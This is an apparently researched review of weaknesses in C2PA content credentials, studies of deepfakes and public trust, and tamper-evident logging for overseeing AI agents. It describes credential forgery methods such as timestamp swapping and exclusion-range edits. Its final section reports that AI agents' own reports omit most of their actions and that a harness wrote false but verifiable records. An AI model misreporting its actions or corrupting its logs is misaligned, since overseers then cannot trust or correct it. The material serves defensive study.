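For the first two goals, this verdict is narrow because it rests largely on revocation. A validator that ignores revocation will accept a new forgery signed with a key its owner has already reported as compromised. An attacker without such a key still can't rewrite somebody else's signed claim, because the signature would fail.

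### Revoked certificates that still passed

The standard makes revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. To check, a validator has to query the status of a particular certificate, which could reveal what its user is looking at. The standard forbids the main alternative, downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it locally. Golaszewski and colleagues want revocation checks to be mandatory and argue that lists protect privacy better. Their privacy argument is hard to rebut, since downloading the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate the validator is checking.

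Checking for revocation is optional, and in September 2025 the available tools skipped it by default. Horshack's forgeries failed validation when a user forced the check. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to change the default. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

Golaszewski and colleagues later checked an AI image signed by the Z6 III with two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so even Verifieddit didn't show users why the signature was invalid.

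Their summary dates Nikon's revocation to November 2025, but September is almost certainly correct. The summary, dated 23 April 2026, places the Adobe result "over six months" after the revocation, which is impossible if Nikon acted in November. PetaPixel had also reported by 22 September that the forced checks were failing.

### Dates and places that changed after signing

The researchers also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. They described the messages between the signer, the time service and the validator mathematically, and assumed an attacker who can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. They then used a software tool called CPSA to work out the different ways the exchange could go, including any in which a security goal fails.

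The analysis showed that the signer and the validator can end up with different timestamps. The timestamp covers the camera's signature and is created after it, so the data the camera signs doesn't refer to the timestamp. Somebody can therefore replace the timestamp on a genuine file without invalidating the camera's signature. When the researchers did this, the Content Authenticity Initiative's public validator displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

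An honest time service signs only the current time, so any replacement timestamp it issues should be later than the original. Suppose an engineer photographs a cracked sensor on a delivery robot and gets a timestamp for 3 March, and the robot injures somebody on 5 March. The robot's owner could circulate a copy stamped 10 March and say that nobody had reported the crack before the accident. The engineer can disprove this with the original file, but an investigator who has only the copy would not know that an earlier timestamp existed. Golaszewski and colleagues propose including timestamped evidence in the data that the device signs, so that nobody could swap the timestamp unnoticed.

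Changing a location can be even easier, because the Pixel 10 Pro leaves GPS data in an exclusion range. The researchers changed the location in one of the phone's photographs without needing a signing key or a compromised phone. ProofMode Verify, another conforming validator, accepted the file and displayed the false location.

Nothing failed here under C2PA's definition of weak file integrity, which doesn't cover excluded bytes. But a person who sees a location next to a valid credential will naturally assume the credential covers it.

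Exclusion ranges can undermine timestamps too. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, used them to alter a photograph of a lottery ticket after the draw, and validators still accepted the file with a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. The time service had worked correctly, and its timestamp proved that a signature existed before the draw, but that signature didn't cover the numbers in the picture.

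A dishonest signer can ignore C2PA's instructions on exclusion ranges, so the protection depends on validators enforcing them. None of the tools Buchanan could find flagged the ticket. Neal Krawetz, who co-wrote the Maryland-led study, had already included large exclusion ranges in a public list of C2PA's flaws more than a year earlier, in June 2025.

C2PA can't abolish exclusions altogether. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that software has to recalculate after inserting the signed manifest, so the signature can't cover them. Buchanan suggests that the standard specify exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and that validators reject any other exclusion.

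### Validators that disagree

Conflicting answers are not unique to the Nikon image. Golaszewski and colleagues found that widely used validators could disagree about whether a file was valid, and even about whether AI had made it. They blame missing information, such as which version of the standard a signer followed, as well as overly permissive rules and weak certification.

Validators can also agree about a signature but give users different impressions. *More C2PA* (2025) describes two browser extensions that both accepted a photograph signed through Adobe but displayed different details about it. This account covers only one photograph, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

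When validators disagree about a doubtful photograph, the company submitting it to a regulator can attach only the result from a validator that accepted it. The regulator would do better to run its own check and record which validator, settings and trust list it used.

### Manifests that contradict watermarks

A credential can pass every cryptographic check and still mislead people because of what its signer left out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) studies files whose manifest describes human editing while a hidden watermark identifies the picture as AI-made.

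Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and added a watermark developed by Meta to each one. They then signed two versions of every watermarked image, one with a manifest that disclosed the AI model and one with a manifest that recorded only a human edit. According to the researchers, the credential standard allows a signer to omit the AI origin. All 1,000 signed files had cryptographically valid manifests and detectable watermarks.

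The full test set had 3,500 files:

| Files | Manifest | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | none |
| 500 | none | present |
| 500 | discloses AI | present |
| 500 | records only a human edit | present |
| 1,500, after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot | records only a human edit | present |

The researchers also uploaded one picture to the Content Authenticity Initiative's validator, once with each manifest. The validator labelled it AI-generated with the first manifest and human-edited with the second, and didn't check for the watermark either time. It also showed a warning that the certificate's issuer was unrecognised, because the researchers had signed the files with a certificate they made themselves. This would have given an attentive user some reason for doubt. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from an ordinary editing program would remove the warning,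 which seems likely, but they didn't test one.

Their solution is a joint check that reads both signals and flags a file when the watermark indicates AI but the valid manifest doesn't. It classified all 3,500 files correctly. The watermark explains much of this success. It carries 256 bits, and the detector reports a match when it reads at least about 75% of them correctly. On an unmarked picture it should get about half right by chance, with a standard deviation of:

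```
0.5 / √256 = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points
```

The threshold is eight standard deviations above chance, so false alarms should be extremely rare. The lowest score among the marked files was 90%, even after cropping or the simulated screenshot. The experiment shows that a joint check works well when the watermark is strong and the checker has access to the detector. Outside the laboratory, a checker may not know which company's watermark to look for, and if the watermark doesn't survive, the misleading manifest is the only signal left.

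Contradictions can also arise without dishonesty. Somebody may open an AI image in an editing program, adjust the colours and export it with a credential that records only the adjustment. Nemecek and colleagues suggest requiring signing programs to look for existing watermarks first. This would catch many accidents, but the program would need access to the right detectors.

The joint check also can't determine which signal describes a picture more accurately. Both a camera photograph with a small AI repair and an entirely AI-generated scene can carry an AI watermark, so a person still has to find out what AI changed.

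### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for deceptions that make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. These attacks depend on how validators display their results and how people interpret them, so even technically accurate information can help the attacker.

A trivial AI edit can discredit a genuine photograph through its manifest as well as its watermark. If someone used an AI tool to remove a piece of litter from the picture of the driverless taxi, a validator might display only "AI-modified", and people might doubt the whole scene.

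Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit took place and, when possible, a small preview of the original. Viewers could then see that the litter had disappeared but the taxi had not moved. This requires platforms to keep the detailed manifest, or at least let people download it. It may also conflict with privacy. If a newsroom has removed the preview to protect a bystander, the validator has no original to show.

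In the opposite attack, an attacker strips the manifest and watermark from an AI image, then adds a manifest that presents it as a camera photograph and signs it with a stolen certificate. A validator with an up-to-date trust list can reject the signature if somebody has discovered and reported the theft. Otherwise, as Young and colleagues acknowledge, even a validator designed to show only high-confidence results may display the false history.

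The warnings about low-security devices that Young and colleagues proposed would not have helped with Buchanan's forgery, because it appeared to come from an app at the highest security level.

A third attack changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata, so that a current disaster looks old or an old one looks current. Validators can block it by ignoring unsigned dates.

AI detectors can mistake genuine pictures for synthetic ones even without an attack. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October 2026 that Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who had posted them denied this, and Google updated the detector after the investigation. Five cases can't establish an error rate, and the fault was in AI detection, not signed credentials. Signed originals from a trustworthy camera would have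 given the politicians better evidence than their own word.

### What C2PA and the companies have changed

Golaszewski and colleagues report that Google adopted some of their proposed repairs in the Pixel 10 Pro, and that C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 but not in 2.4. Version 2.3 also lets device makers obtain certificates that reflect the security of the device when it signs offline. They still advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

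Much of the apparent conflict between Microsoft's researchers and the Maryland-led team over the conformance programme arises because they are discussing different products. Young and colleagues write that the programme defines and enforces security levels, which apply to products that create credentials, such as cameras. Golaszewski and colleagues complain about missing security requirements, and in the summary of the Maryland-led study, the objection is that the programme has none for validators. The Adobe and ProofMode results support that objection. The level 2 Pixel forgery is a different kind of problem, because C2PA had set a requirement for the product and it still signed a fake after meeting it.

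C2PA can fairly reply that critics sometimes blame it for failing to do things it never promised. It says in its security documentation that the design is meant to prevent unauthorised tampering with content and manifests, but does not protect against someone removing a manifest entirely. It also never promised that signers would tell the truth, which answers part of the criticism about contradictory watermarks. This defence doesn't work for validators that accept revoked certificates, and it is less convincing when supporters promise more than the specification does. Golaszewski and colleagues, for example, cite an Adobe promotional video as misleading.

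The researchers call the underlying cryptography "battle tested" and place the faults in how C2PA integrates it. C2PA can therefore require revocation checks and limit exclusion ranges without developing new cryptography. Every validator would then have to adopt the changes, but that is much easier than repairing millions of phones and cameras.

### Why web certificates were easier to repair

The certificates that secure websites also had serious early failures. In 2011, a genuine issuer produced fraudulent certificates for Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Skype. Browser makers blocked bad certificates and removed negligent issuers from their trust lists, and they later began requiring public logs of new certificates, a system called Certificate Transparency. heise online's *Photo news* compares C2PA to website certificates when discussing the Nikon case, noting that website certificates also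 need regular renewal and can be revoked. On this view, C2PA is having similar early problems and may overcome them just as well.

The comparison with the web gives some reason for optimism, since C2PA uses the same kind of certificate and the web became much safer without replacing it. But the web had several advantages that C2PA lacks.

The few companies that make the most widely used browsers can send a fix to nearly everyone through automatic updates. Content Credentials, however, pass through many separate validators, platforms and editing programs. Nikon could revoke its own certificates within weeks, but it couldn't make anyone's software check for the revocations.

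A website can also replace a compromised certificate and continue as before, because each visit creates a new connection. But when a camera maker revokes a certificate, it may have to discredit genuine photographs along with the forgeries, as Nikon did, and those photographs can't be retaken if the event doesn't recur.

Websites and cameras differ most in who holds the signing key. A bank wants to protect its website's signing key because the bank and its customers would suffer if a thief used it, whereas a camera's owner may be the person who wants a false signature. An issuer can check whether an applicant controls a website's address, but it can't monitor what reaches a camera's signing hardware after the sale.

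## What happens to trust in recordings when fakes are common?

A forged credential misleads the people who accept it, and news of the forgery may lead others to doubt genuine recordings. Philosophers disagree about how much damage that doubt could do. Experiments have tested parts of the dispute, mostly by measuring how people react when a politician calls real evidence fake or when something is labeled as AI-made.

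### Recordings as a check on testimony

Much of what people know about public events comes from testimony, meaning what others tell them. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that audio and video recordings help keep testimony honest.

Sometimes a recording exposes a falsehood. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. In 1974 he handed over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. More often, in Rini's view, recordings influence people without anybody playing them. Someone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have filmed it, which gives them a reason to be accurate even if they are not especially honest.

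Rini worries less about people believing deepfakes than about people learning to distrust every recording. This would start with what Rini calls backstop crises, public disputes over whether an important recording is real. Experts would argue over blinks and lip movements, and most people would believe whichever side they already supported. After several such disputes, a video might have no more authority than a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it. Speakers would then have less reason to be careful about what they say, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

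People have known for decades that anyone can alter a photograph, and they still trust one another. Rini argues that fake videos could do more damage, partly because moving pictures grip viewers more than still ones. Machine learning will also let people flood the public with conflicting videos, Rini argues, and let forgers respond quickly to a challenge. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had captured the incident. Reporters then found two videos of it from different angles, which were convincing partly because hardly anyone could have faked them so quickly. Rini adds that people who doubt a photograph can ask to see a video of the same event, but a video has no obvious backup.

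Rini's argument depends on people being more truthful when they might be recorded. Rini suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, but supports this with examples rather than measurements. The argument also depends on doubt spreading from disputed recordings to undisputed ones. It would count against the argument if the public still believed recordings from sources it knew after several famous disputes. Rini was looking five or ten years ahead in 2020, so researchers can now start checking.

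### How fakes reduce the information in a video

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, uses probability to argue in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry to viewers. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains this through Fallis's comparison with snakes. A coral snake's colouring signals that it is venomous, but some king snakes look much the same and have no venom. Where both live, the colouring is a weaker sign of danger.

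Suppose an investigator receives a video of a delivery robot knocking down a pedestrian. Before seeing it, she thought there was a 10% chance that this had happened. If it did happen, there was a 50% chance that somebody would film it and send her the video. Let f be the chance that she would receive an equally convincing video if it had not happened. Then, after watching:

```
chance that it happened = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × f)
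```

| Chance of a convincing fake (f) | Chance that the accident happened |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 50% | 10% |

The same genuine video could appear in every row. In the last row, she learns nothing from it about whether the accident happened, because she was equally likely to receive it either way. Fallis described something close to this extreme in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), saying that once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, a video will be no better evidence than a drawing.

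The size of f depends on the subject and the viewer. Harris points out that fakes of politicians do little to weaken a video of a friend as evidence, and that a fake is a bigger worry when a video shows a politician using a slur than when it shows one saying a platitude. An expert who can recognise fakes also loses less information than a novice.

Harris also asks whether fakes have to exist before they do any damage. Suppose a politician's opponents plan to fake a video of the politician using a slur, but cancel the plan when a genuine one appears. Viewers of the genuine video could easily have been fooled, although no fake exists. But the mere possibility of a fake can't rule out knowledge, since people learn from testimony even though anyone can lie. Harris concludes that the damage depends on how likely fakes are to exist, which fits the use of f in the example.

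Fallis's probabilistic reasoning is hard to fault, so critics mostly dispute the size of the effect. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) also draws on animal signals, and accepts that deepfakes may increase false positives but argues that the threat might still be negligible. This is reasonable if f stays near the top of the table. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) argues that deepfake technology is not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation. Better generators have weakened any version of this argument that relies on poor picture quality, but viewers can still reject a realistic video because its story is implausible.

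A credential can restore some of the lost information. Suppose f is 5%, half of genuine videos carry a valid signature, and only one fake in 50 does. A valid signature raises the chance that the accident happened from 53% to 97%. A missing signature lowers it to 36%, so honest people who can't sign their videos are less likely to be believed.

### Why people trusted photographs before deepfakes

Rini treats watching a recording as close to seeing the event, so viewers have not needed to rely on the honesty of whoever made it. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that viewers have always relied on other people. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, built and maintained it, even without knowing who they were. Similarly, viewers of a news photograph depend on photographers and editors to follow rules about how to take, alter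 and present pictures.

On this account, a deceptive deepfake breaks those rules, as misleading edits and false captions already did. Deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable but don't change what kind of evidence they are.

Habgood-Coote supports this with the long history of faked photographs. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of supposed spirits, the *New York World* asked who could still trust a photograph. Two years later, Eugène Appert produced photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, combining street scenes, posed actors and the heads of real people. Film-makers used toy boats to recreate naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898. Newspapers of the period routinely touched up their pictures.

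Photographs became more trustworthy largely because photographers changed their behaviour. Newspaper photographers built a professional reputation on truthful pictures and treated "faker" as an insult. Habgood-Coote argues that if deepfakes make it impossible to gain knowledge from recordings, then people could not have gained it in earlier periods either, when faking was common.

This reply works only if someone can enforce the rules. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but someone posting anonymously has little to lose. Habgood-Coote answers that online communities can enforce rules too. In 2014, for example, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started a hashtag that people used to expose Twitter users who were pretending to be Black. Habgood-Coote also suggests banning deepfake forums from mainstream sites and taking down open-source tools. Taking down tools would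 be less effective now that people can run capable image models on their own computers.

Another part of the paper is out of date. In 2023 Habgood-Coote cited clumsy deepfakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin, and the skill and computing power needed to make a convincing one. But untrained viewers in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues often mistook newer AI-generated clips for real ones. The historical argument doesn't depend on fakes being poor, since Appert's were sophisticated. Evidence that people were losing trust even in recordings from organisations with strict, well-enforced rules would be a more serious problem for it.

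Habgood-Coote also criticises people who look only for technical solutions. Content Credentials are a technical solution, but the Nikon case fits his view because revoking the certificates worked only where other organisations' validators checked for revocation.

Both philosophers expect some groups to lose more than others. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have helped Black people in the United States confront a disbelieving public. People whose word others readily accept need recordings less.

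### Does it pay to call real evidence fake?

If Rini's argument is right, deepfakes will make it easier for people to deny what a recording shows. Researchers tested for this effect, called the liar's dividend, in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant saw a real story about one of four politicians, two from each party, who had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. None was still in office or running for it. Some participants read the story as text, and in two of the experiments others watched a video of the remark. The researchers then showed some participants a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. A comparison group saw no reply. Participants then rated whether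 they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

The two experiments that compared text with video gave these increases in support, in standard deviations:

| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | not significant | not significant |
| Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | not significant | 0.14 |

Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the story without a reply said they did not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a reply. The replies even won some support from people in the opposing party.

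The difference between text and video fits Fallis's argument. Anyone could already invent a written story, while convincing video was much harder to fake at the time, so readers had more reason to accept a denial of a text story. But the wording of the replies may explain part of the difference, because politicians denied the text stories but made the more specific claim that somebody had deepfaked the videos.

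The significant result for video in 2022 could be an early sign of the erosion that Rini feared. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. However, the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when people may have been more willing to defend their own side, and it recruited participants through a different survey company. Both experiments came before today's video generators, so video may no longer protect the truth as well as it did then.

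The replies raised support more consistently than they reduced belief. Three experiments found no significant effect on whether people believed the story. The last experiment asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark. Of those who saw no reply, 44% said yes, compared with 36% of those who read the reply about uncertainty and 35% of those who read the one blaming opponents. If some people support a politician more without changing their minds about what happened, proving that a recording is genuine won't reverse that added support.

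Calling a story fake did not significantly lower trust in the media compared with staying silent. This is slight evidence against Rini, but one reply in one survey can't reproduce years of public disputes. Calling a story fake worked better than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly better than a plain denial. Part of the dividend may therefore come from denial itself, which politicians used long before deepfakes. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the small gain in support.

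### What labels and credentials do to belief

A label can make people more suspicious of all videos without helping them tell genuine ones from fakes. To be useful, it has to widen the gap between the share of genuine videos people believe and the share of fakes they believe. Suppose viewers believe 70% of genuine videos and 40% of fakes. If a warning lowers these figures to 55% and 25%, viewers fall for fewer fakes but also reject more genuine videos, and the gap stays at 30 points.

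In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that general warnings about deepfakes didn't help people spot manipulated videos. The warnings did make people more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real.

Information about a particular file can help more. In an early test of provenance displays, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information often led participants to doubt deceptive pictures and videos, especially when it showed that somebody had combined several sources. But when the display marked the provenance record as incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media. They tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the truth of the content. This matters because even a harmless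 resize can invalidate a Content Credential.

Labels that say only "AI-generated" are less informative. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested such labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the same two countries. The labels made headlines seem less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole headline without human supervision, which supports the complaint that simple labels do not distinguish light AI assistance from fabrication.

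However, labels don't always reduce belief. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved their opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labeling the arguments as AI-written didn't significantly change how persuasive they were or how accurate readers judged them to be, although nearly everyone believed the label. This may be because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a news headline largely on trust.

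Labels may also change how people see unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues attached fact-checking warnings to some false headlines. Participants rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than they did when no headline had a warning. AI labels may not have the same effect, but a viewer who often sees them may assume that an unlabelled fake is real. This risk is worth taking seriously because platforms miss so much AI content.

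### Genuine footage from Iran and Ukraine

During Iran's protests in early 2026, people dismissed genuine footage as AI-generated. This differs from the experiments on the liar's dividend, in which the accused politician always made the claim. When footage shows a crowd or a police action, anyone can call it fake, including viewers who sincerely believe it is.

Credentials offer limited help to protesters who can't sign their videos or don't dare to. Their footage then needs support from other evidence, such as recordings by strangers from different angles. Such recordings worked for the American reporters in 2016, but as Rini predicted, they are less conclusive now that one person can generate several matching scenes.

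Ukraine's public broadcaster has decided to use credentials to prove that its footage is real. A broadcaster is in a much better position to do this than a protester, because it wants people to know who published the footage and can manage its own keys. If somebody circulates an altered copy or claims a genuine report is a deepfake, the broadcaster can point to the signed original.

Viewers who think the broadcaster stages its reports would still have no reason to change their minds. Habgood-Coote's account would predict this, since the credential connects the footage to an organisation that people still have to decide whether to trust. Rini might add that the footage now works more like testimony, because viewers rely on the broadcaster's word rather than what they see. Even so, most viewers are better placed to judge a known broadcaster than an anonymous video.

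### The person who reads the result

Every provenance system presents its result to a person, who has to understand it and care enough to act on it. The experiments give reasons to doubt that people will do either. Participants in Feng and colleagues' study misunderstood what a provenance record meant, and the politicians' replies won support even where they didn't clearly change what people believed about the facts.

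A fake can also do harm when nobody believes it. Rini describes a 2018 request on Reddit for a deepfake sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov. The requester expected everyone to know the video was fake, but thought it would ruin Kadyrov's reputation anyway. A label or a failed signature check would not prevent that kind of damage.

Checking also takes time. Harris points out that people who know how to tell real material from fake may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. They may then avoid forming beliefs at all, which protects them from fakes but also keeps them from learning from genuine evidence.

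Most of these studies asked members of the public for quick judgements about material that had little effect on their lives. Someone whose job is to oversee an AI system has more time, more context and a stronger reason to get the answer right, and can ask for the original file or call the person who supplied it. But they may have hundreds of files to review, and they could take a broken credential as a sign that the content is false, as some of Feng and colleagues' participants did. A display that explains which check failed and lists both harmless and suspicious causes would make that mistake less likely.

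## How can a log of an AI system's actions show that it was altered?

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by running programs, editing files or sending messages, and much of the evidence about it comes from logs. Anyone who controls an ordinary log file can change it without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect such changes, using a method that has helped secure websites for more than a decade. But it can't show that the original entries were complete or truthful.

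### What an agent's log should contain

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software deletes the customer database. Investigators will want to know which command it ran, what led up to the command and whether anybody approved it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight things about every action:

| Field | What it would record about the deletion |
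|---|---|
| Intent | the command the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | which safety rules checked the command, and their verdicts |
| Human approval | who approved it, when, and what request they saw |
| Execution | the command that actually ran |
| Effects | what changed, or what error came back |
| Context | what the agent had read, and whether it was working on a test system or the real one |
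| Code | the versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | which other agent, if any, asked for the action |

Each record also needs a timestamp and a model identifier. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes using that identifier to check whether the deployed agent is the one its operator documented. However, a name in a log can't prove which model ran.

A log can mention an action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. Zhao finds a similar gap in AIMS, a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The minimum fields in AIMS include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

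An agent's own report cannot replace a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares reports with logs from 5,115 sessions and finds that the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. Some shortening is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

Even a detailed log usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The best three kept a log that the harness could only add to, but the harness still wrote it.

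### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

Suppose the log of the deletion has eight entries. Entry 6 records the command, but its approval field is empty, and the company would prefer that the field contain a manager's name.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 6, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 7. They can correct entry 7, but that changes its hash too, so they also have to correct entry 8, and so on through the last entry. The chain is then consistent again. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that only a copy of the latest hash held outside the system can expose a complete rewrite.

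The company therefore needs to sign the latest hash and give it to outsiders before anyone has a reason to change the log. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes. Anyone who holds the latest hash can later detect a change to any entry it covers.

A chain is laborious to check because, to prove that one entry belongs to the log, the company has to supply every link from that entry to the signed hash. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs and repeating this with the results until a single hash, called the root, remains.

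A toy hash makes it possible to work through an example by hand. To combine two numbers, add three times the left one to seven times the right one and keep the last two digits. Suppose the eight entries have these hashes:

```
root                         29
                   87                  24
              51        62        81        83
entry hash  12   45   07   63   88   31   50   19
entry        1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
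```

The company signs the root, 29, and gives it to an auditor. This signed summary is called a checkpoint. Later the auditor asks for entry 6. The company sends the entry and three hashes from the tree: 88, 83 and 87. The auditor hashes the entry, gets 31, and works upwards:

```
88 and 31:  3×88 + 7×31 = 481, so 81
81 and 83:  3×81 + 7×83 = 824, so 24
87 and 24:  3×87 + 7×24 = 429, so 29
```

The result matches the checkpoint, so the auditor knows that entry 6 was in the log when the company signed the checkpoint. If the company had added a name to the entry, changing its hash to 32, the same steps would have given 88, 45 and finally 76. A forger could easily find another entry that matches a two-digit hash, but not one that matches a 256-bit hash.

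Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of about a million (2²⁰) needs twenty, or 640 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on a log with 80 million events. A proof took 3 KB, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

The auditor also doesn't have to see the other seven entries, which may contain customers' data. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every event with its own key, so a company can reveal three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. *aiAuthZ* uses a similar separation to delete old data, clearing an entry's encrypted contents but keeping the hashes so the chain can still be checked.

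### Proving that a new log extends an old one

A checkpoint covers the log at one moment, but an agent's log keeps growing. An outsider who holds an old checkpoint needs to know that the company has only added entries since then.

Suppose the auditor received an earlier checkpoint when the log had six entries. The root was then 28, which combined 87, covering entries 1 to 4, with 81, covering entries 5 and 6. The auditor now has the old root, 28, and the new root, 29, and the company sends the hashes 87, 81 and 83.

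```
old root:   87 and 81 give 28
new root:   81 and 83 give 24, then 87 and 24 give 29
```

Both calculations use the same 87 and 81, so the first six entries haven't changed. If the company had altered entry 6 between the two checkpoints, the new tree would contain 88 instead of 81. The old root would come out as 77, and no correctly computed hashes could connect the two checkpoints.

Older designs for secure logs often assumed that the log keeper was honest until an intruder took over. Crosby and Wallach instead assume that the log keeper is untrustworthy from the start, which better fits an AI company whose log might incriminate it. They stress that the log's mathematical proofs are useless unless somebody demands them. A log keeper can safely tamper with any entry or checkpoint that it knows nobody will check.

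### Why outsiders have to compare what they see

The company could also create a "split view" by keeping two logs and showing the regulator the one with the empty approval field and its insurer the one with the manager's name. Each log would have valid signatures and proofs, so neither reader would notice anything wrong unless they compared checkpoints.

An independent party called a witness prevents this by also signing checkpoints. The witness signs a new checkpoint only if the log keeper proves that it extends the last one the witness signed. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, readers wait for a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum, to sign before they trust a log.

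If there are 15 witnesses and readers require 10 signatures, any two groups of 10 witnesses share at least five members. The company could get two conflicting logs accepted only if at least five witnesses broke the rules by signing both. If readers required only eight signatures, one dishonest witness might be enough.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 small witness devices that custodians around the world run for this purpose. One team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so they are not 15 fully independent witnesses. The team wants other organisations to run witnesses as well. Witnesses do not read the entries or check whether they are true, so all 15 would sign a log even if every entry in it were false.

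### How public logs exposed bad website certificates

The web has tested this design on a large scale. Hundreds of organisations can issue a certificate that browsers will accept for any website, and the site's owner may never hear about it. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but didn't announce it. The Google certificate was discovered only in late August, after somebody had used it to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

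Certificate Transparency was the main response to failures like this. Issuers submit new certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and website owners search the logs for certificates they never requested. Chrome began requiring issuers to log Extended Validation certificates, which involve stricter checks on the applicant, in January 2015.

That September, according to SecurityWeek, the logs showed an Extended Validation certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Thawte, an issuer owned by Symantec, had issued it, and Symantec said it had been running a test. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Symantec reported 23 such test certificates, but Google found several more after a few minutes with the logs. Symantec then audited again and found a further 164 for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

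Google told Symantec that, starting in June 2016, all its new certificates had to support Certificate Transparency, or Chrome might show users a warning. Google also demanded an outside security audit. In 2018 Chrome extended the logging requirement to new certificates from every public issuer. Symantec acknowledged that the incident had shown how effective logging could be when website owners monitor the logs.

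The logs exposed the problem largely because browsers required some certificates to be logged. A log alone could not have forced Symantec to submit anything, but once a browser rejects unlogged certificates, an attacker gains little by keeping one out of the logs. Sleevi wrote that logging other kinds of certificate might have exposed the problem sooner. Google also had a strong reason to look for false Google certificates and could recognise one immediately.

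Agent logs usually have neither advantage. An email reaches its recipient whether or not the agent logged it. The log is also normally private, so people affected by the agent's actions can't search it. A company could copy part of the web's solution by having its mail server or payment system refuse any action that lacks proof of logging. This would work only for actions that have to pass through such a system.

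Certificate Transparency also has weaknesses. Browsers normally accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate without checking that the log has included it. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that in newer designs, the user's software itself checks the proof of inclusion, and protection against split views is stronger.

### Events that nobody recorded

An intact log can still be incomplete or false. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's harness write false records. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

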